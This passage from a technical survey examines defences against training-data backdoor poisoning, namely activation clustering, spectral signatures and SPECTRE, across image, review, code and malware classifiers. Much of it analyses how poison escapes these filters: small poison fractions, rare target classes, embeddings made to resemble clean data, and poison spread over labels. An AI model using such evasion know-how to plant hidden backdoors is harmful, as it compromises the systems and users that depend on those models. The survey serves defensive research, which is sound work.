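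$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}.$$

The same procedure on raw pixels had an F1 of 15.8%, about the same as flagging a random half of each class, which would give a precision of 10%, a detection rate of 50% and an F1 of 16.7%. Its accuracy was 58.6%, lower than the 90% that a filter would get by flagging nothing. Clustering pixels worked much better when a third of each class was poison, with an F1 of 86.4%.

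In the traffic-sign tests, the researchers added a Post-it-like patch to stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, much as in the BadNets attack. In the film-review test, they added a fixed signature to positive Rotten Tomatoes reviews and labelled them as negative. Activation clustering separated the poison perfectly in both cases. The poison made up 15% or 33% of its class in the traffic-sign tests and about 10% in the film-review test. The traffic-sign backdoor did not work at 10% or less, which left no successful attack to detect.

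If a class has several natural subgroups, 2-means might separate those subgroups and leave the poison mixed in with one of them. Poison from several source classes might also split by source. Chen and colleagues tested for both problems on their merged class of sevens, eights and nines. The F1 was 99.7% with poison from fours, fives and sixes, and 99.8% when all the poison came from the sixes. They also added poisoned stop signs and speed limit signs to the warning-sign class, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, and separated the poison perfectly.

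These results probably depend on using a network trained with the merged labels. An encoder trained without them may well separate a class's natural subgroups from each other more clearly than it separates poison from clean data. This would fit the below-chance score Dey and Islam got from a clustering filter on DINOv2 embeddings.

To evade the method, an attacker would have to make the poison's embeddings resemble those of the target class without controlling the network's design or training. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this while keeping a convenient trigger such as a sticker, but researchers have since developed attacks that bring the two groups of embeddings together.

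### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

Because 2-means always returns two clusters, it splits clean classes as well as poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to tell which classes are poisoned.

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes a cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the examples in the cluster. Let $l$ be the number of examples that the new model assigns to their existing label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other label. The score is $l/p$, and the researchers suggest treating a cluster as poison if its score is below 1. For example, a model trained without the stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits should usually classify them as stop signs. The most common other label also identifies the source class, which the defender needs to relabel the poison.

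The relative size test takes much less computation. If the defender assumes that poison makes up at most a certain share of any class, they can flag any cluster that contains less than that share of the class. Clean classes should split more evenly.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance from the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance from the members of the other cluster. The example's score is

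$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score for the class is the average over all its examples. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 if the clusters run into each other. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison.

The researchers tried all three tests on ten classes, with and without poison. The table shows six of those classes. The cluster size is the share of the class in the smaller cluster.

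| Class | Smaller cluster: poisoned / clean | Silhouette: poisoned / clean | Reclassification score: poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Merged digits 7 to 9 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
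| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Reclassification worked best by a wide margin. Over all ten classes, no poisoned cluster scored above 0.13 and no clean one below 3.5. However, it takes a lot of computation, since a defender who checks clusters one at a time has to train a new model for each. It also relies on the poison having the wrong label. A retrained model would probably give clean-label poison the label it already has, making the cluster look clean.

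The size test has less room for error. Two of the clean classes split 30/70 and the poisoned warning signs split 29/71, so no sensible threshold can separate them reliably. The test worked for the other nine poisoned classes, where the smaller cluster held 15% of the examples or less.

Silhouette scores for clean and poisoned classes overlap, ranging from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both when clean and when poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. On their ten classes, flagging scores of 0.15 or more would catch seven of the poisoned classes with no false alarms. Flagging scores of 0.10 or more would catch nine, but would also flag three clean classes. A trusted clean data set would help by showing what score to expect from each class when clean, but it would not help with the warning-sign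 class.

Clusters that match the poison almost perfectly still have low silhouette scores, probably because of the reduction to 10 components. Independent component analysis normally rescales all the components to have the same variance. If poison and clean data differ along one component, the other nine still add to every distance, including distances within a cluster. A rough calculation, assuming that those nine are normally distributed and that each group varies little along the one that separates them, gives a score of about 0.24 for a class with 9% poison, 0.18 with 15% and 0.12 with 30%. A clean class cut in half scores about 0.06. The measured scores broadly follow this pattern, with the negative reviews near the top and the warning signs at the bottom. If this explanation is right, the silhouette test, like the size test, becomes less useful as the share of poison grows.

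A person can also inspect the clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the images in each cluster or arranging them in a mosaic, which made the stickered stop signs obvious. For the reviews, they extracted each cluster's main topics. The smaller cluster's topics included the attacker's signature and the words "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

### Why 2-means loses small groups

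In all of these experiments, poison made up at least 9% of the class. Smaller groups are harder because of what 2-means optimises. As He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains, minimising the total squared distance to two centres is the same as maximising

$$N_1 N_2\,\|m_1-m_2\|^2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the clusters and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their centres. For a given distance between the centres, the product $N_1N_2$ is largest when the clusters are equal in size. The algorithm can therefore prefer an even split of the clean data to an uneven split that isolates the poison. *Clustering* (2018) describes the same tendency, noting that k-means may cut through a dense cloud of points to avoid having too many in one cluster.

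A simple model shows when this happens. Dividing the quantity above by the square of the class size gives $e(1-e)|D|^2$ for the correct split, where $D$ is the gap between the clean and poisoned means. This is the same as the variance that the poison adds to the class. The alternative is to ignore the poison and cut the clean data in half. If the clean data are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the direction of the cut, the centres of the two halves are about $1.6\sigma$ apart, which gives

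$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1.6\sigma)^2 \approx 0.64\,\sigma^2.$$

So 2-means should choose the correct split only if $e(1-e)|D|^2$ is greater than $0.64\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is measured in the direction where the clean data vary most. The gap $|D|$ has to be at least 2.7 standard deviations with 10% poison, 8 with 1%, and 25 with 0.1%.

The rescaling in activation clustering changes these figures. It shrinks the gap along with everything else in that direction, so the clustering finds the correct split only if $e(1-e)|D|^2$ is more than 1.75 times the variance within each group along the gap. The gap has to be 4.4 standard deviations for 10% poison, 13 for 1% and 42 for 0.1%. But rescaling also keeps large variation in the clean data along an unrelated direction, such as lighting, from determining the split. This could be one reason independent component analysis did better than principal component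 analysis, which doesn't necessarily rescale.

Clustering can also fail because the algorithm improves its starting centres step by step and may settle on an even split when the uneven one is better. The reduction to 10 components may discard the direction that separates the poison from the clean examples, especially if the poison adds little variance.

When 2-means misses a small group, the tests that follow are unlikely to detect it. Suppose a class contains 50 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones, and 2-means splits it roughly in half. The clusters are then similar in size, and the silhouette score is low. If either half is left out of training, the model will still classify most of that half correctly, because at least 98% of its images are clean. The class therefore passes all three tests, and the poisoned images stay in the training data.

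Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, identify the same weakness and note that very small class poison fractions are common in dirty-label attacks. They replace 2-means with DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. It counts how many examples lie within a fixed distance of each example, treats those with enough neighbours as the core of a cluster, and joins cores that are within that distance of one another. The number of clusters depends on the data, and a small cluster forms as easily as a large one if it has enough members, a minimum they set at 20. The filter removes examples outside every cluster as outliers, so it may still remove a poisoned group too small to form a cluster.

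DBSCAN can also divide a varied clean class into several clusters, so the defender cannot assume that a small cluster is poison. Guo and colleagues subtract the centre of some trusted examples of a class from the centre of a cluster in that class, then add the difference to the embeddings of trusted examples from other classes. If the network then assigns most of those examples to the suspect class, the cluster is probably poison. In their experiments, with poison making up as much as 55% of a class, this method outperformed activation clustering on every task. Unlike activation clustering, it needs a small trusted set.

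Chen and colleagues had also tried DBSCAN and found 2-means the most effective in terms of speed and accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because 2-means has little difficulty with clearly separated groups of the size Chen's team used.

Other researchers have used Gaussian mixture models, which estimate the size and spread of each cluster instead of favouring equal ones. The 2021 overview by Guo and colleagues describes one such filter, designed for triggers as subtle as a single changed pixel, where 2-means often fails to separate the poison. The filter chooses the number of clusters automatically, then blurs the images in each one and checks whether the network's predictions change. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 96% and 99% of the poison and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the clean images. It is unlikely to recognise a poisoned cluster if the trigger survives blurring.

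## Scoring each class along its directions of greatest variance

Activation clustering tends to miss poison that makes up only a small part of its class. Spectral signatures, the other label-conditioned filter published in 2018, instead finds the direction in which a class's embeddings vary most and removes the examples furthest out along it. This works if the poison is the main source of variation in that direction, but natural differences between clean examples are often larger. SPECTRE, a successor from 2021, tries to cancel out those differences first.

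### The spectral signatures filter

Tran and colleagues train a network on the suspect data, then treat each class in four steps:

1. Compute the mean $\bar h$ of the class's embeddings and subtract it from each embedding $h_i$.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction of length 1 in which the class varies most.
3. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
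4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest amount of poison that the defender thinks the class could contain.

They then train a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

Because the score is squared, the filter removes examples from both ends of the direction. The defender does not know which end the poison is at, so the filter may also remove some clean examples from the other end. Removing 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned examples allows for clean examples that score higher than some of the poison.

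The researchers expect poison to stand out because a trigger alone can determine the label, so the network learns to give the trigger a large effect on the embedding. They plotted a class with 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones. Projections onto $v$ clearly separated the two groups, but the lengths of the embeddings overlapped substantially. The filter did not work when applied to raw pixels instead of embeddings.

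### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors, whose triggers were a single pixel or a small X or L shape. They ran each one twice, once with 250 poisoned images added to the target class's 5,000 clean images and once with 500, amounts they call 5% and 10%.

| | 250 poisoned images | 500 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before filtering | 74% to 99.8% | 90% to 99.9% |
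| Runs in which the filter removed all the poison | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Most poisoned images left in any run | 57 | 7 |
| Attack success after retraining | 0% to 8.3% | 0% to 8.2% |

The poison explains little of the success rates of around 8%, because a network trained on clean data made the same mistake about as often. In all 36 runs, the success rate after retraining was at most 1.5 percentage points above a clean network's.

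The filter did worst against weak backdoors. With 250 poisoned images, it left between 7 and 57 of them in five runs, and in all five the attack had succeeded less than 90% of the time before filtering. In each of the other 13 runs, it left at most one. This fits the researchers' explanation, since the trigger should affect the embedding less when the network relies on it less. They found a similar pattern in a second network design, VGG, where the worst run left 23 of 500 poisoned images and had one of the weakest backdoors.

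They also tested whether a more varied clean class would hide the poison, by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". When they added a trigger to car images and labelled them as pets, the filter removed all the poison in all eight runs. When they added a trigger to pet images and labelled them as cars, it left at most six poisoned images. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in every run. As with Chen and colleagues' merged digits, this result may depend on the network having learned the merged label.

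### The cost of filtering every class

The filter does not identify the target class, so it removes examples from every class. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images per class, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If there are 250 poisoned images, at least 3,500 of the removed images are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. Allowing for 500 doubles these figures. The retrained networks were still between 92.2% and 93.0% accurate on clean test images, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on the full clean set. CIFAR-10 has many images in every class, though, and filtering might reduce accuracy more on a smaller data set.

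Dey and Islam found that spreading deletions over all the classes can also make a good score look bad. Tamang ran the filter on 4,708 chest X-rays in two classes, 235 of them poisoned, and converted the scores to ranks within each class. Limited to 235 flags in total, the filter found 31% of the poison, or about 73 images. The target class held about 31% of the data, so only about 72 of the flags should fall there. The scores had therefore ranked the poison almost perfectly.

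The same conversion to ranks explains most of the drop in AUROC that Tamang reports on CIFAR-10, from 0.934 with 1% of the images poisoned to 0.811 with 5%. Even a filter that ranked all the poison in the target class above all the clean images would have scored only about 0.96 at 1% and 0.85 at 5%.

### Why small amounts of poison escape

Poison adds a variance of $e(1-e)|D|^2$ to its class, where $e$ is the fraction of the class that is poisoned and $D$ is the gap between the clean and poisoned means. When $e$ is small, some natural difference between clean images may produce more variance than the poison does. The direction $v$ then follows that natural difference, and the scores are only weak evidence of poison.

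Measurements by Tran and colleagues give a rough idea of when this happens. When they labelled 500 planes with a trigger as birds, the poison moved the class mean by 6.2. Since the shift is $e|D|$ and $e$ is 500/5,500, the gap was about 68, and the poison added a variance of about 384. The total variance along $v$ was about 473, which leaves about 90 for the ordinary spread of the images in that direction. The clean birds had a variance of only about 285 in their most variable direction, so the poison determined the direction of greatest variance. If the gap and the ordinary spread stayed the same with less poison, the total would fall below 285 at about 230 poisoned images. The same calculation for cars labelled as cats gives about 80. Using fewer poisoned images may also shrink the gap, in which case these thresholds would be higher.

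Hayase and colleagues found a similar range in practice. They added a one-pixel trigger to images of trucks and labelled them as deer, again with 5,000 clean images in the target class, then compared spectral signatures with SPECTRE. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned, all from the target class.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no filter | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Attack success afterwards | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
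|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0% |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 2% | 30 | 0% |

The attack worked with about 64 to 256 poisoned images, and filtering with spectral signatures did not stop it. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more often after filtering than before. The researchers attribute this increase to the loss of clean images, but the filter removed fewer than 200 of them. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so chance may account for much of the difference.

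Spectral signatures caught none of the 125 poisoned images, whereas random deletion would have caught four or five. The method also caught none in four other attacks of the same size with different triggers. The poisoned images were probably closer to the centre along the natural direction than many clean ones, so the filter kept them.

How many poisoned images the filter needs before it works depends on the trigger. When Hayase and colleagues used faint stripes instead of a pixel, spectral signatures removed only 19 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. *CatBack* (2025) reports an attack on tabular data that the filter failed to stop in more than 75% of cases, even though it was given the true amount of poison. The filter was again less effective against smaller amounts of poison.

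One remedy is to score examples along several directions at once. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that summarize code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. With 1% poison, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average after filtering with one to three directions, but only 11% of the time with 10 to 50. This would be expected if natural variation takes up the first few directions. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer directions worked better, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, and most attacks succeeded either way.

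### Whitening the clean data

Adding directions does not help if the poison lies in a direction of low variance, as Hayase and colleagues often found. SPECTRE instead changes the scale of each direction, so that the clean data vary equally in all of them. This is called whitening. If the clean embeddings in a class have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_{\text{clean}}$, whitening replaces each embedding $h$ with

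$$\tilde h = S_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}(h-\mu_c).$$

In the earlier speed-limit example, the variance from lighting was 10, higher than the variance of 7.84 along the gap between the clean and poisoned signs. Whitening reduces the lighting variance to 1 but leaves the variance along the gap at 7.84, because the clean signs already had a variance of 1 in that direction. The direction that separates the poison then ranks first.

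The defender has to estimate the clean mean and covariance from data that include the poison. SPECTRE does this with an algorithm that Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues had developed for Gaussian data. The algorithm first pairs up the examples and takes the difference within each pair, which cancels the mean and lets it estimate the covariance separately. It then looks for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would if the data were Gaussian with the estimated covariance. If it finds one, it drops the examples with the most extreme values of that function and estimates the covariance again, repeating until no such function remains. It estimates the mean with a similar loop that looks for directions with too much variance.

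The examples dropped at this stage only affect the estimates. SPECTRE later scores every example in the class, including those.

### How many dimensions to keep

A CIFAR-10 class has too few images to estimate the covariance robustly in all 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first projects the embeddings onto the $k$ directions in which the class varies most. With $k = 50$, the covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries instead of about 8.4 million.

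This makes the estimate practical, but with 5% poison the theoretical guarantee would still require on the order of a million examples, and clean data that are Gaussian. The evidence for SPECTRE on data sets of this size therefore comes mainly from experiments.

The filter's success depends heavily on $k$. If $k$ is too small, the projection can discard the direction that separates the poison. If it is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data have many extreme values, which distort the covariance estimate. Hayase and colleagues needed a $k$ of at least 85 for one attack with 31 poisoned images. For another attack, with 500 poisoned images, they needed a $k$ of at most 55, and the filter could fail completely at 60.

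| Choice of $k$ | Average share of poison removed | Lowest share in any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen automatically | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

SPECTRE chooses $k$ automatically by trying many values. For each one, it removes the suspects, computes the covariance of the remaining examples, and uses it to whiten the whole class, suspects included. If the suspects are the poison, the remaining examples are clean, so the poison stands out sharply after whitening and raises the average outlier score. SPECTRE keeps the value with the highest average.

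### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, SPECTRE must give each embedding a single score. It could use the squared projection onto the top direction, as spectral signatures does, or the squared distance from the centre, which counts all directions equally. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) explain in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that the projection can miss outliers in other directions, while the distance can miss a group shifted in a shared direction if its members are no further from the centre than ordinary examples.

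Their solution is to spread a total weight of 1 over all the directions, giving more to those with high variance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data, they choose the matrix of weights $U$ that maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(U\Sigma) + S(U), \qquad S(U) = -\mathrm{tr}(U\log U),$$

where $U$ has no negative weights and $\mathrm{tr}(U)=1$. The first term is larger when the weight is on directions of high variance. The second is the quantum entropy, which is larger when the weight is spread out. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

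SPECTRE uses a rescaled version of the solution. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance of the whole class after whitening and $\lambda_1$ its largest variance in any direction. The score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\mathsf T} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lambda_1 - 1}\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For each principal direction of $\tilde\Sigma$, this means squaring the example's projection onto that direction and weighting it in proportion to

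$$\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda_1-1}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance in that direction. Clean data should have a variance of about 1 everywhere after whitening, so the weight depends on how much extra variance there is.

When $\alpha = 0$, all the weights are equal and the score is $|\tilde h_i|^2/k$, the squared distance from the centre divided by the number of dimensions. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top direction $v$ and the score becomes $(v\cdot\tilde h_i)^2$. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives the top direction about 55 times as much weight as a direction with no extra variance.

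They compared these choices on three attacks. In the attacks with two or three pixels, different groups of poisoned images carried different pixels, which spreads the evidence over more than one direction. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering with each score.

| Attack | Poisoned images | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
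| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

With 500 images and one pixel, the poisoned images varied a lot in many directions. This pulled the top direction about 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means, so projecting onto it did not separate the groups well. Distance from the centre worked because the poison was far from it in many directions. With 62 images, only one direction carried a useful signal, and giving the others equal weight diluted it.

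### Where SPECTRE succeeds and fails

When the poison consisted of truck images labelled as deer, SPECTRE reduced attack success to 0.2% or less in every pixel attack. It reduced the success rate of stripe attacks, which had been as high as 99.6%, to 2.1% or less. Hayase and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack, in which the attacker makes deer images hard to classify and adds a trigger. SPECTRE removed all the poison whenever the attack had succeeded more than 10% of the time. Spectral signatures caught all the poison in some of these attacks and none in others.

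Activation clustering also did poorly in this comparison, even though the researchers specified which of its two clusters contained more poison. Against the one-pixel attack, it removed 375 of 500 poisoned images in one test and 54 of 250 in another, and the attack still succeeded at least 82% of the time.

Hayase and colleagues' appendix reports exceptions to the claim in their published abstract that SPECTRE removes backdoors completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. They repeated the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks with nine other pairs of classes. With one pixel, SPECTRE always removed at least 94% of the poison. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer labelled as cars and only one of the dogs labelled as cats. The dog attack succeeded 67% of the time after retraining, compared with 53% without a filter. Using more poisoned images did not always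 make the filter effective either. With 500 planes labelled as trucks, SPECTRE removed 374, and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time.

The researchers suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer, so the embeddings they used no longer separated the two groups. Whitening can enlarge a small gap between the groups, but it cannot create one. Attackers can aim for this overlap, and both filters do much worse against attacks designed to make poison resemble the clean members of its class.

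### Finding the target class

SPECTRE avoids filtering every class by first identifying the one the attacker most likely targeted. It tries many values of $k$ on each class, as described above, and picks the class with the highest average outlier score. Hayase and colleagues report that this found the right class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. With 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removes 375 images, of which only about 125 are clean, whereas filtering every class would remove 3,750.

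The saving depends on the attack having a single target class. If an attacker puts poison in two classes, the procedure as published filters only one of them. It always picks a class to filter, so it would also delete images from a data set that contains no poison.

The defender still has to estimate the poison fraction. The exact value matters little as long as it is high enough. In three attacks, the share of poison removed barely changed once SPECTRE had removed as many images as there were poisoned ones. But if the defender assumes 100 poisoned images and there are 250, the filter removes 150 images and leaves at least 100 poisoned ones behind.

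### Why the covariance estimate has to resist the poison

Whitening each class with its own covariance, poison included, would be much simpler, but it would cancel the variance from the poison along with the natural variation. In the speed-limit example, it would divide the variance of 7.84 along the gap by 7.84 and the variance of 10 from lighting by 10. Every direction would then have a variance of 1, so the direction that separates the poison would no longer stand out.

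Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) turn this into a formal counterexample in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They place all the poison at one point, along a direction in which the clean data vary much less than in any other. Without whitening, the top direction can be almost at right angles to the one that separates the poison. The filter then deletes mostly clean examples, and the poison fraction rises. After whitening with the ordinary covariance, the data vary equally in every direction, so a filter that uses only the top one is in effect picking a direction at random, and in a high-dimensional space that direction will almost certainly separate the poison poorly.

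They also prove that a robust estimate solves the problem under certain conditions. The clean and poisoned embeddings must both be Gaussian, and in every direction the poison must vary less than the clean data. Let $\rho = |S_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}D|$ be the gap after whitening, and let $\xi$, which is below 1, be an upper limit on the poison's variance after whitening. For any power $m$, there are constants $c$ and $c'$ such that if

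$$\rho \ge c\sqrt{\log(1/e)+\xi},$$

the filter reduces the poison fraction from $e$ to at most $c'e^m$, with a probability of at least 90%. The proof first shows that the top direction after robust whitening points nearly along the gap. It then uses the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution to show that few poisoned examples fall below the cut-off.

This condition is easier to meet for rare poison than the spectral signatures condition, which requires a squared gap proportional to $1/e$. If the poison fraction falls from 5% to 0.5%, that required squared gap becomes ten times as large, while $\log(1/e)$ less than doubles. Part of the improvement comes from assuming Gaussian data, which have far fewer extreme values than the spectral signatures condition allows. The theorem also requires even more data than the covariance estimate alone, on the order of $d^2/e^3$ examples for embeddings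 of $d$ numbers, so it does not cover a class of 5,000 images.

In the experiments by Hayase and colleagues, ordinary whitening helped in some attacks, though less than robust whitening. Against 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and nearly all with robust whitening. Against 500 poisoned images with three different trigger pixels, it removed 153, 336 and 490 respectively. The filter in the counterexample uses only the top direction, but the entropy score uses all of them, which probably let it catch some images that were unusually far from the center overall. In one stripe attack, however, ordinary whitening removed only 407 of 500 poisoned images, compared with 457 without whitening.

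### Small misses over many rounds

Even a filter that misses only a little poison may eventually fail if training never stops. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They adapted SPECTRE to filter out suspicious participants in every round, based on the average embedding of each participant's examples from the target class. With 3% of participants malicious, the attack's success rate on handwritten digits approached 100% over 12,000 rounds, because a little poison got through each time and the effects accumulated. The attack took longer to succeed against SPECTRE than against the other defences they tested.

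They keep the filter but limit how long the model trains on filtered data. One model trains on everything, and a second, "shadow" model trains only on participants who pass the filter and stops before it learns the backdoor. The first model handles most inputs, but when it predicts the target class, the shadow model's prediction is used instead. With 15% of participants malicious, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time after 1,200 rounds with this arrangement and 99% of the time with the SPECTRE filter alone.

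## When clean examples are not a uniform majority of the class

The filters described so far estimate what clean data look like from the same class they filter. This works if the clean examples outnumber the poison and form a single group. Either condition can fail alone. Poison can outnumber the clean examples in a small class even if the clean examples all look alike, and a large class with hardly any poison can still contain several natural groups.

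### Small classes

If an attacker adds 150 poisoned examples to a class, they make up 2.9% of the class when it has 5,000 clean examples and 43% when it has 200.

Many real data sets are long-tailed, with a few common classes and many rare ones. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, point out that poison dominates the target class when that class is rare. They study an attacker who also controls training, but this point depends only on the class sizes and the amount of poison. Suppose that the sizes of ten classes fall by a constant ratio from 5,000 to 50, for a total of about 12,400 examples. Poison equal to 1% of the data set would add 124 examples, and if they all carried the rarest label, they would make up 71% of that class.

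Once more than half of a class is poison, the filters remove clean examples and keep poison. A rule that deletes the smaller cluster deletes the clean data. A distance filter does much the same, because the clean examples are now further from the class mean than the poison is. The network then learns the class mostly or entirely from poison. The speech-command attack had already passed the halfway point, since 60% of the recordings labelled "left" were poison.

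Activation clustering can fail before poison makes up half of a class. According to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the published code treats a class as poisoned if its smaller cluster holds less than 35% of the examples. If a class has 200 clean examples and the clustering separates them perfectly from the poison, the class will still pass this test with anything from 108 to 371 poisoned examples. With more than that, the clean cluster is the one that looks suspicious. In a class with 5,000 clean examples, the attacker would need about 2,700 poisoned ones to pass.

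Small classes also make it hard to decide how many examples to delete. Spectral signatures deletes 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned examples, so a defender who suspects 150 deletes 225. If the filter ranks all 150 poisoned examples first, it also deletes 75 clean ones, which is 1.5% of a class with 5,000 clean examples but 37.5% of a class with 200. If the class of 200 contains no poison, the filter deletes all of it. The defender could suspect a percentage of each class instead, but if they assumed 5% poison, the filter would delete only 26 of the 350 examples in the smaller class when poisoned, leaving at least 124 poisoned ones.

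### Very large classes and poison spread over many

Imbalance can also help an attacker who targets the largest class. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a trigger to images from nine small classes and labelling them as the one large class. On handwritten digits, activation clustering caught 62% of the poison when the large class was twice the size of each small one, 32% when it was 100 times as large, and 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. On CIFAR-10, with a BadNets-style trigger, raising the ratio from 2 to 100 cut the detection rate of spectral signatures from 56% to 30%.

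Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the large class dominating the class statistics and the small classes making them noisy. But the poison was in the large class, which had plenty of examples, so part of the decline is probably simpler to explain. Sorting by label concentrates the poison less as the large class grows. At a ratio of 2, the large class holds 18% of the data, and sorting makes the poison fraction about 5.5 times as large. At a ratio of 200, it holds 96%, and sorting barely changes the fraction. This can't be the whole explanation, because SCALE-UP, a detector that tests how stable predictions are instead of clustering embeddings, also went from catching all the poison at a ratio of 100 to catching 0.1% at 200.

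In a balanced data set, an attacker can get the same effect by spreading the poison over every label, for instance by training the network to label triggered examples from each class as the next class. If 250 poisoned examples are spread evenly over ten classes of 5,000, each class gets 25, or about 0.5% of the class. This is the same as the global fraction, so sorting the data by class does not concentrate the poison.

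Sorting still removes the differences between classes, and each mislabelled example still sits among images unlike it, but that may not be enough. In the earlier worked example, poison at 0.5% of a class would add a variance of 0.71 along the gap, below the noise threshold of about 0.9 for a CIFAR-10 class.

Spreading the poison across classes does not defeat a filter if each class still contains enough of it, as in the digit test by Chen and colleagues, where poison made up 10% of every class. Spreading also probably makes the attack harder, since the network must learn a different answer for each class from 25 examples per label, instead of a single answer from 250 examples with the same label.

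### Natural groups and labelling errors

The formula for the variance that poison adds to a class, $e(1-e)|D|^2$, applies to any subgroup, poisoned or genuine. Suppose that 5% of the genuine speed-limit signs are electronic displays, and that their embeddings are as far from those of painted signs as the stickered stop signs' embeddings were. They would add exactly as much variance as 5% poison. If a filter deletes them, the retrained network may fail to recognise electronic signs at all. Testing the group by reclassification may not prevent the deletion, because a network trained without electronic speed-limit signs could easily classify them as some other sign.

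Labelling errors look even more like poison. A stop sign that an annotator mislabelled as a speed limit differs from the attacker's version only in having no sticker. Deleting it does no harm, but it counts toward the fixed number of images the defender has decided to delete. If a class contains 200 such errors and 50 poisoned images, a defender who removes 75 images may remove mostly errors.

In the earlier tests on merged classes, networks trained with one broad label did not keep its subgroups far enough apart to confuse the filters. The *Jigsaw Puzzle* study is a counterexample. Yang and colleagues used 149,534 Android apps, about 90% of them benign and the rest malware from 400 families. Their attacker, a malware author, wants only one family to pass as benign and adds a trigger to benign apps without changing their labels. The attack poisoned 0.1% of the benign training apps, or roughly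 90 apps, and no malware. The researchers ran activation clustering on three attacks, each protecting a different family, and on clean networks for comparison.

| Protected family | Benign class, smaller cluster: clean / poisoned | Benign class, silhouette: clean / poisoned | Malware class, smaller cluster: clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 43% / 30% | 0.11 / 0.13 | 4% / 4% |
| Leadbolt | 31% / 26% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 4% / 4% |
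| Tencentprotect | 32% / 44% | 0.12 / 0.11 | 4% / 4% |

The malware class contained no poison, but it split into clusters of 4% and 96% every time, with silhouette scores of 0.34 to 0.36, higher than any Chen and colleagues measured on a poisoned class. A defender who trusted either the cluster sizes or the silhouette score would have deleted around 400 genuine malware samples. Family sizes ranged from 1 to 2,897, so those samples could well have come from a single family. If they did, the filter would have made the classifier worse at detecting that family.

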